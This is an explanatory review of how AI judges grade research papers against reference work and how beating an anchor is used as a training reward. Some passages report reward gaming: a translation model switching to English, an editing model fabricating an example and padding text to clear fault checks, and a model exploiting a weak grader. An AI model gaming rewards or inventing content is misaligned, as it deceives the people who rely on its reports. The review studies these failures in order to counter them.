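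In a further test, Chen and colleagues gave each of 30 new groups of agents one human idea to start from. These groups did about as well as 30 others that chose their own direction. The agents therefore didn't seem to need human guidance for this type of task, but they were still drawing on human ideas, because all the groups had access to the same survey of published research.

### Typical work and best work

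The agents also had an advantage in selection. For each fault, their result was the best of roughly 150 methods, while there were only about four human ideas to choose from on average. If all the methods were equally good and their scores varied randomly, the highest of 150 scores would be expected to land about 2.6 standard deviations above the true value, and the highest of four about one. With a standard deviation of five points, selection alone would give the agents a lead of around eight points. That could explain much of their 14-point lead on flattery but little of their 57-point lead on jailbreaks.

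SciSlopBench's human papers had all passed review at leading venues, but its AI papers include every submission to Agents4Science, which rejected 199 of the 247. The benchmark therefore compares average AI papers with selected human ones. Project APE sets an even higher standard by comparing AI papers with papers from leading economics journals. Losing to these human papers doesn't mean that an AI paper is worse than most human research, since much of that research would lose to them too.

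The right comparison depends on how people will use the AI system. Someone who plans to read whatever it produces should compare its typical paper with a typical accepted one. A laboratory that can generate many papers and keep the best should compare its best paper with the anchor, provided it can reliably identify that paper. Chen and colleagues had a benchmark that could score 150 methods without anyone reading about them. If the work were 150 papers whose value depended on their arguments, someone would have to judge them all to find the best.

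The agents in that experiment wrote a short paper describing each method before training began, but the study compared the methods' scores, not the papers. It shows that AI agents can produce competitive alignment research when the goal is to raise a measurable score. No one has yet tested whether they can write an alignment paper that experts would prefer to a respected human one, and Chen and colleagues caution that their results may not extend to open-ended research that is hard to evaluate.

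## Can papers of known score give a new paper an absolute grade?

A win against one accepted paper shows only that a new paper is better than that one, but evaluators often want a grade, such as 6 out of 10, that means the same for every paper. Showing the judge scored examples (past papers with their reviewers' grades) has so far been a poor way to get such a grade, partly because the reviewers' grades are uncertain and partly because language models seem to make little use of them.

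### How well is a paper's quality known?

Reviewers of the same paper often disagree. Fan Huang and Hongyu Zhou, in *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment*, measured the *reliability* of scores for 8,655 submissions to ICLR 2025. Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between papers, as opposed to differences between reviewers of the same paper. For one reviewer's score it was 0.327. Each paper had about four reviewers, and the average of their scores had a reliability of 0.663. A standard formula connects the two numbers. If one score has reliability r, the average of k scores has reliability

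k·r / (1 + (k − 1)·r)

By this formula, a paper would need about 19 reviewers for its average score to reach a reliability of 0.9.

The average scores had a standard deviation of 1.16 points, so the standard error of one paper's average is about 1.16 × √(1 − 0.663) ≈ 0.67. A paper with an average of 6 could plausibly deserve a score between 4.7 and 7.3. Very high and very low averages also tend to be too extreme. If the typical submission scores 5, a paper that scored 8 probably had somewhat generous reviewers, and our best estimate is that a very large panel would give it 5 + 0.663 × 3 ≈ 7.

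The most direct evidence comes from NeurIPS, another leading machine-learning conference, where two independent committees reviewed the same 882 papers in 2021. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (2023), by Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, reports that the committees disagreed about 203 papers, or 23%, compared with about 35% if they had accepted the same numbers at random. One committee accepted 206 papers, and the other accepted only 99 of those. Rejections were more repeatable, since about 85% of the papers that one committee rejected were also rejected by the other. The paper also concludes that a more selective conference would make more arbitrary choices, which is a reason not to rely on prizes and other top honors to identify excellent papers.

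The two committees' average scores had a correlation of 0.586, which estimates the reliability of an average. It is lower than the 0.663 from ICLR, where reviewers can read each other's reviews before finalizing their scores. Feilian Huang (2026), in *The Review Lottery*, used nine years of ICLR reviews to estimate that a second committee would reverse 20–25% of decisions, with no clear trend over time. But ICLR's scale changed. Reviewers could give only 1, 3, 6 or 8 in 2020, and 1, 3, 5, 6, 8 or 10 from 2022 to 2025, so a 6 from one year may not match a 6 from another.

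Among 126 of the ICLR 2025 papers, the reviewers' average score had a correlation of 0.568 with later citations, and it also predicted citations among the accepted papers alone.

In alignment research, even a large panel might not settle a paper's quality quickly. Contrast-consistent search, a method for finding out what a language model treats as true from its internal activity, attracted many readers after its publication in late 2022. By one estimate, the alignment community still took four to eight months to decide that it was bad, and some researchers would dispute that verdict. A reviewer can find poor writing or a missing comparison in a few hours, but judging whether a paper's insight is useful may require experiments that nobody has run yet. Older papers are safer as scored examples because researchers have had time to test them. However, a language model may have learned their reputations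 from its training data, which would make it seem a better judge than it is.

### Acceptance as an absolute bar

An *absolute bar* is a standard that work meets or fails regardless of how good other work is. For research, the usual example is acceptance at a named conference. This is only roughly absolute, because a conference that accepts about a third of its submissions every year raises its standard when the submissions improve.

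*Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of the AI Scientist, a system that chooses an idea, runs experiments and writes them up. The team submitted three of the system's papers to an ICLR workshop, where reviewers knew that some submissions were AI-written but not which ones. In 2025, one of the papers received scores of 6, 7 and 6, above the average acceptance threshold. The organizers said they would very probably have accepted it if the team had not withdrawn it as planned.

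How much this shows depends on how selective the venue was. The workshop accepted 70% of submissions and the main conference 32%, and the team judged that none of the three papers was good enough for the main conference. The number of attempts also matters, because if each paper had a one-in-three chance of passing, at least one of three would pass 70% of the time. People had also selected the most promising outputs at each stage before the papers went to reviewers.

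Yamada and colleagues also built an automated reviewer and tested it on ICLR 2025 papers. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its success rates on accepted and rejected papers, was 66%, the same as they calculated for human reviewers from the NeurIPS experiment. But it accepted 52% of the papers it should have rejected, compared with 17% for humans, and rejected 17% of the papers it should have accepted, compared with 52% for humans. A paper that passes this reviewer has therefore met a much lower standard than one that passes a human committee.

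### Showing the judge scored papers

Huang and Zhou tested whether scored examples would correct this kind of leniency. Their test set contained 232 ICLR 2025 submissions spread across the whole scale, with 30 papers at each score from 2 to 8 and as many as they could find at 1, 9 and 10. The judge was GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, which read only titles and abstracts. They tried five ways of scoring:

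- *Direct rating:* the judge grades each paper from 1 to 10 on its own.
- *Rating with scored examples:* the judge also sees the abstracts and average scores of the three most similar papers in a set of 100 from ICLR 2024.
- *Group rating:* the judge grades five papers together.
- *Elo rating:* the judge picks the better of two papers, with about ten random comparisons for each paper.
- *Swiss tournament:* the judge also compares pairs, but over eight rounds that match papers with similar records.

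The researchers rescaled the results of the last two methods to run from 1 to 10. In the table, inflation is the average amount by which a grade exceeds the human score, and the typical error is the square root of the average squared error.

| Method | Rank correlation with human scores | Inflation | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct rating | 0.422 | +2.13 | 2.90 |
| Elo rating | 0.410 | +0.67 | 2.20 |
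| Group rating | 0.388 | +1.98 | 2.81 |
| Rating with scored examples | 0.369 | +2.51 | 3.22 |
| Swiss tournament | 0.080 | +0.04 | 2.59 |

The scored examples made the grades slightly worse. The drop in correlation is small enough to be chance, but the inflation also went up, and the examples should at least have reduced it. None of the methods gave good absolute grades. Giving every paper the average human score of 5.16 would have produced a typical error of 2.16, lower than any in the table.

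Huang and Zhou blame the choice of examples. They had picked papers whose reviewers all gave the same score, and reviewers seldom all agree that a paper is excellent or terrible. The examples were mostly 3s, 5s and 6s, with none above 8, so the judge couldn't learn from them what a 9 looks like. Their scores had a standard deviation of 1.66, compared with 2.16 for the test papers. The average score of the three examples shown with each paper varied even less, with a standard deviation of 0.93.

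The narrow range explains why the judge might misplace very good papers but doesn't explain the inflation. The examples averaged 5.14, almost the same as the test papers' average, so a judge that used them should have put roughly half of the new papers below the typical example. Instead, 94% of its grades were between 6 and 8. All three human reviewers had given one paper a 1. The judge saw it beside examples that had scored 3, 3 and 5, wrote that it might not equal the best of them, and gave it a 7.

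The researchers also checked whether the judge moved its grades toward the examples' scores, and found that it didn't (the correlation was −0.119). But a judge that ignored the scores would give much the same result, and the simplest explanation for the 7 is that the judge did ignore them.

Two other models gave mixed results. With Llama 3.3 70B, the examples reduced inflation from 3.42 to 3.03 points. With GPT-OSS 120B, they reduced it from 0.99 to 0.89, but the rank correlation fell from 0.194 to 0.024. Newer models may use examples better, particularly if they read whole papers.

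### Ordering and placement

A judge can put papers in roughly the right order and still grade nearly all of them too high. Direct rating and Elo rating ordered the 232 papers about equally well. But with a pass mark of 6, direct rating rejected only 4.3% of the papers that human reviewers had scored below 6, while Elo rating rejected 66.4%.

To test how well each method ordered the 8,655 ICLR 2025 papers, regardless of where its grades fell on the scale, Huang and Zhou moved each method's pass mark until it rejected 59.5% of them, the same share as the human scores did. The new mark for direct rating was 7.67. They measured agreement using *Cohen's kappa*, which is 0 for agreement by chance and 1 for perfect agreement. Moving the pass mark raised direct rating's kappa from 0.004 to 0.112, ahead of Elo's 0.079, and direct rating used about a quarter as many judge calls as Elo. Comparing papers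 in pairs had improved where the grades fell on the scale, partly because the researchers stretched the results to fill it, but it hadn't improved the order.

Asking the judge several times doesn't correct placement either, because averaging reduces random error but not the judge's leniency. On the smaller set, averaging five direct ratings raised the rank correlation from 0.396 to 0.482, but kappa at the original pass mark stayed at about 0.05.

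These results suggest that it is better to have the judge grade papers of known score as if they were new than to put them in its prompt. The evaluator can then match each of the judge's grades to a human score. If papers that the judge rates 7 have an average human score of 5, a new paper rated 7 gets a 5. Examination researchers use old scripts in a similar way to carry a grade boundary from one year to the next. The method works even if the judge can't learn from examples, but it requires the known papers to resemble the new ones.

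Correcting a judge's ratings against papers of known score can't add information that the judge lacks. Direct rating had an ordinary (Pearson) correlation of 0.405 with the human scores. After the best straight-line correction, the typical error would be 2.16 × √(1 − 0.405²) ≈ 1.98 points, much better than the original 2.90 but hardly better than the 2.16 from giving every paper the average score. Most of the remaining error comes from poor ordering, which only a better judge can fix. On the full set of ICLR 2025 papers, direct rating had a rank correlation of 0.204 with the reviewers' average, while a single human reviewer's score had a correlation of 0.445 with the average of the others.

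### Does a judge follow a score it is given?

A more direct test is to give the judge a score for the new paper itself. *Guiding LLM Peer Reviewers* (Preiss and Yang, 2026) did this with 98 health papers that specialists at a British university had graded from 1 to 4. The prompt told the judge that another model had already scored the paper, and to depart from that score only if it found substantial evidence in the text. For each paper, the researchers supplied every score from 1 to 4 in turn.

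The judge's final score matched the supplied one in 31.89% of cases, and the correlation between the two was 0.32, so the supplied score had very little influence. A judge that ignored the supplied score and always gave a paper the same grade would match one of the four supplied scores, or 25%.

When the supplied score was the specialists' own, accuracy rose in all seven combinations of model and prompt analyzed in detail. The smallest gain was from 49.0% to 55.1%, and the largest was from 63.9% to 84.4%, with Llama 3.1 405B, the largest model. Most of the papers deserved about a 3, so the judges may have accepted suggestions that seemed plausible and ignored the rest. A real evaluator wouldn't have the correct score to supply, so these gains are an upper limit on what a predicted score could achieve with these judges.

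The written reviews help explain why judges are lenient. Preiss and Yang had another language model check whether each point in the specialists' reports also appeared in the judge's review, with half credit for a partial match. The judge's guided reviews covered 76–79% of the specialists' reasons for a higher score on papers it had first graded too low, but only 20–24% of their reasons for a lower score on papers it had first graded too high. A judge that misses most of a paper's weaknesses will overrate it, and showing the judge other papers' scores won't reveal them.

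### Ranking papers in pairs

Judging papers in pairs avoids grades. In *From Replication to Redesign*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o mini compare random pairs of the 7,158 papers submitted to ICLR 2024, then fitted a Bradley–Terry model to the results. Three million comparisons cost about $1,350. The researchers used the model to select as many papers as the conference had accepted. These papers later averaged 20.0 citations, compared with 19.4 for the papers people had accepted and 8.6 for a random selection. Papers chosen by direct ratings averaged 11.4, because most ratings were 6 or 7 and so couldn't separate the best papers from the good ones.

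The result seems to contradict Huang and Zhou's finding that direct rating orders papers at least as well, but the two studies measured success differently, one by citations and the other by reviewers' scores. In Huang and Zhou's smaller citation test, Elo rating also did better than direct rating (correlations of 0.308 and 0.238).

Zhang and colleagues also report that their system accepted 41.0% of the papers that people had accepted, which they describe as roughly on par with the 48.0% overlap between the two NeurIPS committees. That comparison doesn't account for acceptance rates. ICLR accepted 31% of the papers, so a random selection would have matched 31%, while chance would have given 22% at NeurIPS. Based on their published counts, Cohen's kappa is 0.14 between the system and the human decisions, compared with 0.34 between the two NeurIPS committees.

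The system also had biases. It accepted 12% of learning theory papers, compared with 50% for people, and 56% of robotics papers, compared with 32% for people. The papers it favored were closer in topic to others at the same conference, which suggests that it undervalued unusual subjects. At ICLR 2023, ten institutions produced 43.8% of its top-tier papers, compared with 27.0% of those that people chose. The prompt had no field for authors or institutions, so this preference may have come from topics and writing style, or from papers the model had seen in training.

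These biases would carry over to an absolute grade. An evaluator can turn pairwise verdicts into a grade by comparing a new paper with papers of known score and finding the score at which it would win half the time. But if the judge dislikes theory, a theoretical paper would lose to applied papers that deserve lower scores, and its grade would be too low. To avoid this, the known papers would have to be of the same kind as the new one.

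### A scale tied to reference classes

Safety researchers have tried to define an absolute scale by describing who could have produced work at each level. Baig, Joren and Benton, in *TASTE* (2026), asked ten AI safety researchers to grade 135 research proposals that Claude Opus 4.6 had generated. The proposals were plans for four-month projects, not finished papers. The scale was:

| Score | Reference class |
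|---|---|
| 5 | An idea worthy of a full-time, experienced alignment researcher |
| 4 | An idea from a research fellow on a good day |
| 3 | An idea typical of a research fellow |
| 2 | Surprisingly good for a language model, but weak for a person |
| 1 | A typical idea from a language model |

According to the one example in the instructions, a study of models that pretend to share their trainers' aims would have deserved a 5 in December 2024. The date matters because the same proposal would now repeat published work.

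When researchers graded alone on the shared scale, their preferences between two proposals for the same question matched other researchers' preferences 53% of the time, barely better than chance. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their grades. Agreement was 68% for the revised preferences in which researchers reported strong confidence.

Discussion did not help consistently. Agreement among all revised preferences was only 49%. Strongly confident researchers agreed 59% of the time before discussion and 68% after, but these figures come from 70 and 58 comparisons, so the rise could be chance. Averaging the two partners' original scores gave 57%, which suggests that if discussion helped, it did so by correcting mistakes that averaging preserves.

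Transcripts of the discussions show which mistakes those could be. Of 129 disagreements, 17% arose because someone had misread the proposal, 6% because the text confused both researchers, and 9% because one of them didn't know of earlier work. Talking can resolve these. But more careful reading won't settle the 23% that came from different expectations about the facts, such as how widely a technique would work, or the 21% that came from weighing importance, feasibility and novelty differently.

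Baig and colleagues built their benchmark from pairs of proposals that a strongly confident researcher had scored at least two points apart. A few proposals appeared in many of the 166 pairs, so they limited each proposal to ten appearances, which left 92 pairs. Scores from researchers outside the original discussion agreed with the benchmark's answers 77% of the time. The best of 19 language models, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time. This is weak evidence of ability, because the best of 19 models guessing at random would also be expected to score about 60%. However, Fable 5 improved from 48% to 60% as it spent more effort on reasoning, which is harder to explain by luck. One researcher supplied about 40% of the answers, so the benchmark measures agreement with a narrow set of judgments.

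Describing the scale helped some models more than examples did. Fable 5's accuracy rose from 46% to 60% when it saw the researchers' instructions, which included the scale, and was 59% when dozens of graded proposals were added. The graded proposals raised Kimi K3's accuracy from 59% to 66% but lowered Claude Opus 5's from 51% to 41%. The models' explanations often relied on shortcuts, such as which techniques a particular researcher seemed to like. With only 92 pairs, differences of a few points mean little, but there is no sign that examples reliably teach a model the standard.

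Low agreement between judges can also make AI work look as good as human work. In a side experiment, researchers compared AI-generated proposals with reworded human ones, and each side won about half the time. This doesn't show that the two were equally good, because the researchers also agreed with each other only about half the time, and judges whose choices are close to random will produce a win rate of about 50% whatever the real difference in quality.

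### What a usable set of scored papers would need

The reference set would have to cover the whole scale, which ordinary samples don't. Only 20 of the 1,071 scores the safety researchers gave were 5s. An evaluator would need to seek out outstanding and very poor papers, then have new reviewers score them, because papers picked for an extreme score tend to deserve a less extreme one.

Each score level would need several reference papers. Huang and Zhou's Elo ratings correctly ordered just over 75% of pairs whose human scores differed by at least four points. If a single verdict were that accurate at a four-point gap, the odds of winning would grow by a factor of 3^(1/4) ≈ 1.32 per point under the Bradley–Terry model. Placing a new paper with a standard error of one point would then take at least 50 comparisons with papers near its own level. Spread over the six scores that ICLR reviewers could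 give in 2025, that is eight or nine papers per score, and more if the new paper's rough level isn't known in advance. Using several papers per score also keeps any one paper's topic or style from defining that score.

Accurate scores for the reference papers require more reviewers than a conference provides. Choosing papers on which four reviewers agreed is a poor substitute. If reviewers' errors follow a normal distribution with the same spread for every paper, the average of four scores is no more accurate when the four are identical than when they differ. Agreement helps only to the extent that some papers are easier to judge than others. Bringing 50 ICLR papers from four reviewers each to 19 would take 750 new reviews, which is a lot of work but only has to be done once. The evaluator should also keep some of these papers out of the reference set and grade them as if they were new, since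 the error on those papers shows how far to trust the grades.

More reviews would not settle the score of an alignment paper whose value depends on how future AI systems will behave. Two reviewers who expect different behavior from those systems can both read the paper carefully and give it a 3 and an 8, and the average of 5.5 would reflect neither opinion. An evaluator could leave such papers out, but the reference set would then be little help in grading new papers of the same kind. If the evaluator kept them, with both scores and the reasons for each, a judge could at least see which assumption the grade depends on.

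## What happens when beating a reference is the reward in training?

Developers can use comparisons with an anchor to train a model as well as to test one. In *reinforcement learning*, a model attempts a task many times, a judge or a program gives each attempt a number called the *reward*, and the training algorithm makes high-reward attempts more likely. If the reward comes from beating the anchor, the model gets better at winning that comparison. Whether its work also improves depends on how often it already wins and how easy the judge is to fool.

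The simplest reward is 1 for a win, 0 for a loss and usually 0.5 for a tie, so the average reward is the win rate. A *margin* reward also depends on the size of the win or loss. For example, a slight win might earn 1 point, a clear win 2 and a strong win 3, while the corresponding losses earn -1, -2 and -3. A *similarity* reward measures how closely an attempt resembles a reference answer, so the attempt doesn't have to beat the reference.

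### Why the anchor's score cancels out

Many developers now train with *group relative policy optimization* (GRPO). For each task, the model produces a group of attempts, and the algorithm compares each attempt's reward rᵢ with the average for the group. The result is the attempt's *advantage*:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − group mean) / group standard deviation

Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Only score differences within the group matter, so if all the attempts get a 9, they all have an advantage of zero, just as if they had all got a 2.

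This has an odd consequence for anchors. Suppose a judge grades four attempts 5, 6, 7 and 8, and gives the anchor a 6. Subtracting the anchor's grade changes the rewards to −1, 0, 1 and 2. The group mean falls from 6.5 to 0.5, so every attempt is as far from it as before. In general, for an anchor with score a,

((rᵢ − a) − (mean − a)) / SD = (rᵢ − mean) / SD

The anchor no longer appears in the formula, so a developer who rewards "points above the published paper" this way is training on ordinary grades. Replacing the published paper with a terrible one would not change the training.

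An anchor changes the advantages only if the reward uses it as a threshold or the judge reads it alongside each attempt. For example, a reward of 1 for grades above 6 and 0 for all others turns the four grades into 0, 0, 1 and 1. A judge that reads the two pieces together can either name the better one or estimate the margin between them. Subtracting the anchor's grade from the attempt's does not change the advantages if the two were graded separately.

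### When every attempt wins

With a win-or-lose reward, a group is useful only if it contains both wins and losses. If each of G attempts has an independent probability p of beating the anchor, the chance that they all get the same result is

p^G + (1 − p)^G

The table gives this chance for groups of eight attempts, and the average number of the 28 pairs in a group that the verdicts separate. The pair count is based on the same reasoning that explains why middling anchors are best for ranking models.

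| Chance of beating the anchor | Groups with only wins or only losses | Pairs separated, out of 28 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.8% | 14.0 |
| 80% | 16.8% | 9.0 |
| 90% | 43.0% | 5.0 |
| 98% | 85.1% | 1.1 |

At a 98% win rate, the model learns nothing from 85% of the groups, although the developer pays for eight attempts and eight judgments in each. An anchor that is far too strong fails in the same way. If the model beats it 2% of the time, 85% of groups contain only losses. Larger groups help but are expensive, and even with 64 attempts per task, 27% of groups would contain only wins at a 98% win rate.

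When the win rate is high, the few losses can also mislead the model. In a group with seven wins and one loss, the loss has an advantage of −2.65 and each win has one of +0.38, so the algorithm weights the loss about seven times as heavily as each win. If the judge wrongly rejects one good attempt in fifty, a model whose attempts should all win will have a 98% win rate, and all of its losses will be the judge's mistakes.

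These figures assume that the model has the same chance of beating the anchor on every task. As in ranking, the anchor has to be well matched on individual tasks, not just on average, so a developer should check the win rate on each task before training.

### Grades that bunch at the top

Ordinary grades fail in the same way if the judge gives most attempts the top mark. *GRRM* (Yang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) measured how often judges give the top mark in machine translation, where good answers often differ only slightly. When Gemini 2.5 Pro graded translations one at a time, it gave 28–64% of them the top mark, depending on the test collection. When it read all the candidate translations of a sentence together, the range fell to 22–40%. For DeepSeek-R1, the range fell from 19–47% to 3–13%.

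If each translation independently had a 64% chance of getting the top grade, all four in a group would get it 17% of the time. The real share is probably higher, because an easy sentence tends to get four good translations.

Yang and colleagues then trained two small judges, one that graded translations separately and one that read the whole group, and used each to reward a 7-billion-parameter translation model. With the first judge, rewards rose quickly and stayed near the maximum, but the model had learned to answer in English even when the task asked for another language. Its average score for translating from English into seven European languages, as graded by a different model, fell from 65.7 to 8.2 out of 100. With the second judge, the score rose to 83.9. The two trained models scored almost the same from Chinese into English (89.0 and 89.9), so a developer who tested only that direction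 would have missed the failure.

Reading the group together requires no anchor, but Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the best of four bad translations still gets a positive advantage. They suggest adding an absolute quality requirement. A fixed anchor could supply one, but the model would then learn nothing from a group in which every attempt lost to the anchor.

*Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* (2026) describes a way to train software agents that combines automated tests with comparisons between attempts. The tests first divide the attempts into passes and failures. The model then compares each attempt only with others that had the same result. The comparisons favour useful progress towards a solution among the failures, and efficient work and a well-targeted fix among the successes. They adjust the rewards, so successful attempts can still earn different amounts, but a limit on the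 size of the adjustments preserves the distinction between passing and failing.

The same design could work for research papers, with a win over a respected paper replacing the tests. But a judge's verdict on a paper is much less reliable than a good software test, so more of the passes would be false.

### Rewarding similarity

A similarity reward rarely gives two long answers identical scores, because they almost never overlap with the reference equally. *BLEU*, a measure from machine translation, counts how many of an answer's words and short phrases (up to four words) also appear in the reference, and penalizes answers that are too short. Researchers had long considered it too crude for open-ended writing.

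Chang, Kim and colleagues (2025) found in *BLEUBERI* that BLEU works better than its reputation suggests. On about 900 pairs of chatbot answers from Chatbot Arena, BLEU with five reference answers agreed with the human voter 74.2% of the time. A large *reward model*, a model trained on human preferences to grade answers, agreed 75.6% or 77.6% of the time (the paper gives both figures). Always choosing the longer answer agreed 65.1% of the time. The quality of the reference made a large difference. With a single reference, agreement was more than 72% when Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote it and 60.9% when a very small Qwen model did, which is worse than always choosing the longer answer.

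The researchers then trained three models with GRPO on 5,000 instructions, using either BLEU or a reward model as the reward. They also tried ordinary fine-tuning, which trains the model to imitate the reference answers directly. The table shows average scores on four benchmarks, including MT-Bench and two versions of Arena-Hard.

| Starting model | Before training | Fine-tuning | BLEU reward | Reward model |
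|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 34.3 | 40.0 | 44.6 | 45.9 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 30.1 | 32.2 | 33.8 | 36.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 29.1 | 33.2 | 32.2 | 31.6 |

BLEU did nearly as well as the reward model on the two Qwen models and slightly better on Llama, where plain imitation did best. Random rewards barely changed the larger Qwen model and made the smaller one worse, so the gains on those models came from BLEU itself.

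Evidence from human readers is weaker. Two of the paper's authors compared 120 pairs of answers without knowing which model had written each one. One judged the BLEU-trained model's answer at least as good as the answer from the model trained with a reward model in 67.5% of pairs, and the other did so in 52.5%. These figures include ties, so the second reader may have slightly preferred the model trained with the reward model.

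These small models learned from references that were mostly better than anything they could write, so moving closer to the reference usually improved their answers. A model that can already write a better answer than the reference would lose reward for doing so. BLEU also agreed poorly with other measures of quality in mathematics, where two correct solutions may share few words. A similarity reward for research papers would favor repeating the reference's wording and penalize a different but equally good argument.

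### Expert work as the opponent

The reference to beat can also be an expert's answer. In *Escaping the Verifier*, Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov (2025) trained one language model to play two roles, a writer and a critic. The writer answers a question. The critic compares that answer with an expert's and either picks the one it judges to be the expert's or declares a tie. The writer earns a reward when the critic mistakes its answer for the expert's, the critic earns one when it picks correctly, and both can earn a partial reward for a tie.

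In an earlier version, the critic read one answer at a time and guessed whether an expert had written it. As the writer improved, these guesses became little better than chance, and the rewards became noisy. Showing the critic the expert's answer as well let it compare the two, and allowing ties proved crucial. When the writer's answers are as good as the expert's, a critic that calls a tie every time gives them all the same reward, so the writer stops changing instead of adjusting to random verdicts.

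The method beat the best alternatives that also trained without a program to check answers, by 13.7 percentage points on a number puzzle and 8.2 on mathematics problems. On the puzzle, it nearly matched training with such a program. In poetry, with GPT-5 as the judge, its win rate against expert poems was 19.1 points higher than the best alternative's.

A critic trained this way learns to recognize expert answers rather than good ones. If the writer produced answers that were recognizably better than the expert's, the critic would earn its reward by rejecting them. The critic may also rely on style. *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) warns that labeling all expert text good and all model text bad encourages this. Its method labels a model's reasoning good if it reaches the same answer as the expert's, and adds deliberately damaged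 expert reasoning to the bad examples, so that style no longer reveals the label. Reliance on style matters for research papers because the number of cross-references alone is often enough to tell an AI-written paper from a human one.

The critic also has to keep learning. *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (2026) points out that a critic trained only on the model's early outputs may keep rewarding features that no longer distinguish human work from the model's. Its method alternates between updating the model and retraining the critic on the model's recent outputs. Cai and colleagues also keep old answers and mix them into the critic's training so that it can still detect earlier faults.

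Retraining the critic makes the reward harder to exploit, but it also changes what a given win rate means. A 40% win rate against the same expert answers may indicate more skill late in training than early on, because the critic has improved.

### Opponents that improve with the model

Another way to keep wins and losses balanced is to replace the anchor as the model improves. Lei, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Writing-RL*, did this for long pieces of writing:

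1. The model to be trained and four stronger models each answer every writing instruction.
2. A judge grades the five answers, and a program sorts them from worst to best.
3. During training, the model first competes with the lowest-rated answer, which is about as good as its own. It earns 1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss.
4. After a win, the next-best answer becomes the opponent for that instruction. After a tie or loss, the opponent stays the same.

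The average score on three writing benchmarks rose from 82.2 to 84.5 for a Qwen model and from 84.0 to 87.3 for a Llama model. Versions trained to imitate the reference answers scored 82.0 and 84.1, about the same as the starting models. Lei and colleagues consider the changing opponent critical to their results.

One win is enough to advance, and the model never goes back to an easier opponent. The judge agreed with people only about 75% of the time, so some wins will be judging errors. A model with a 10% chance of winning would advance after ten attempts on average, perhaps to an opponent it can't beat. Requiring several wins would reduce this risk. Once the model beats the strongest reference on most instructions, the method has the same problem as any fixed anchor that is too weak.

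Some methods take the reference from the model's own outputs. For creative writing, *Writing-Zero* (2025) picks one attempt at random from each group as a temporary reference and compares the others with it. *Open Rubric System* (2026) points out that this needs far fewer comparisons than judging every pair. For eight attempts, it takes seven comparisons instead of 28. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) uses a similar scheme but judges each pair in both orders, which takes 14.

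Because the reference comes from the same group, it is equally likely to have any quality rank among the eight attempts. The others therefore beat it about half the time on average, however good the model becomes. But if there are no ties, the reference is the best or worst attempt in a quarter of groups. A perfect judge then gives the other seven the same verdict, so the comparisons don't show which of them are better.

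For image generation, *OneReward* (2025) uses a reference that is a copy of the model whose weights are a running average of recent versions. The copy improves during training but lags behind the model. The paper warns that a poor reference makes comparisons too easy and may lead the model to exploit the reward.

A fixed reference is useful because its quality is known, and that advantage is lost if the reference changes during training. A rising win rate against a report that a client paid for is evidence that the model's work is getting better. But if the model is compared with one of its own recent attempts, the win rate stays near 50% whether the work is improving or getting worse in ways the judge can't detect. Judges' preferences also aren't always transitive, so each version might beat the one before it while the last loses to the first.

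Lei and colleagues' ordered list of references avoids some of this loss. The references change, but each is a stored answer, so the developer can see how many instructions have reached the strongest one. With any moving anchor, a developer can also keep a fixed set of human work out of training and have experts compare the model's outputs with it from time to time.

### Learning what the judge likes

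A model can still find outputs that the judge overrates, even when the anchor is well matched. Researchers have shown that outputs with no useful content can win against fixed baselines. A fixed anchor may make such outputs easier to find, because a trick that beats it once will probably keep working.

Oh and colleagues' tests of AI-written papers show how quickly this can happen, even without training. The researchers gave Claude Haiku 4.5 a list of a paper's faults, such as repeated sentences and tables not mentioned elsewhere in the paper, and asked it to fix them over three rounds. They told it not to invent experiments, numbers or citations, and never showed it a score or a formula.

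The editor often removed the measured fault without improving the paper. Once, it deleted a repeated sentence and lost four citations with it. When the text never mentioned a table, the editor filled the paper's conclusion with references to three sections, three tables and two figures, most of which added nothing to the argument. Another paper lacked a concrete example, so the editor made one up, with a question, answers and numbers that were not in the research records.

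The revised papers had fewer faults on average than the human papers on three of the six measures. Their distance from the human averages, summed over all six, grew from 1.78 to 2.31. General instructions to improve the paper reduced the distance to between 1.40 and 1.68.

Oh and colleagues then added a second model that checked each edit against the original paper, the experimental results and the code, and reversed any edit these sources didn't support. With this check, the total distance fell to 0.52. Without the check, 23% of revision rounds broke a rule, such as the requirement to keep all citations and reported numbers, compared with none with the full system.

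The improvement partly reflects the scoring. A revised paper that stated it had no concrete example received half credit on that measure, while the human papers got no such allowance. The system could also edit images, which the simpler methods couldn't. These results therefore show that checking the records prevents some obvious damage, but reviewers might not prefer the revised papers.

Training puts much more pressure on a judge than three rounds of editing. *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (Ye and Benton, May 2026) tested this on alignment research. Claude Haiku 4.5 read research proposals and wrote a 1,000-word plan for the best first experiment on each. The stronger Claude Opus 4.5 stood in for a human expert and graded the plans from 0 to 100, where 50 meant the level of a median alignment researcher. Haiku itself did the everyday grading,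 because Ye and Benton wanted to find out how much training a developer could do with only occasional help from the expert.

Training directly on the expert's grades raised them by 18 points. Training on the weaker grader's grades also raised the expert's grades at first, but within a few hundred steps the expert's grades began to fall while the weaker grader's kept rising. Even if the developer had stopped training when the expert's grades peaked, the model would have gained only 39% of the 18 points.

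Collecting the expert's feedback on the model's latest plans and fine-tuning the weaker grader on it at regular intervals recovered the whole gain with about a tenth as many expert grades. Giving the weaker grader detailed scoring rules based on the expert's feedback recovered about 35% of the gain, no better than the original instructions, and giving it examples of the expert's grading helped little.

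A parallel experiment on short stories, with a smaller model, helps explain why the feedback had to be fresh. When Ye and Benton restarted training from the beginning, a grader trained only on the original model's stories could not recover the full gain, but graders also trained on later stories could. The two kinds of grader were about equally accurate on the original model's stories and differed only once training had changed the writing. Written criticism also mattered, since a grader trained only on the expert's numerical scores failed within 200 steps after every update.

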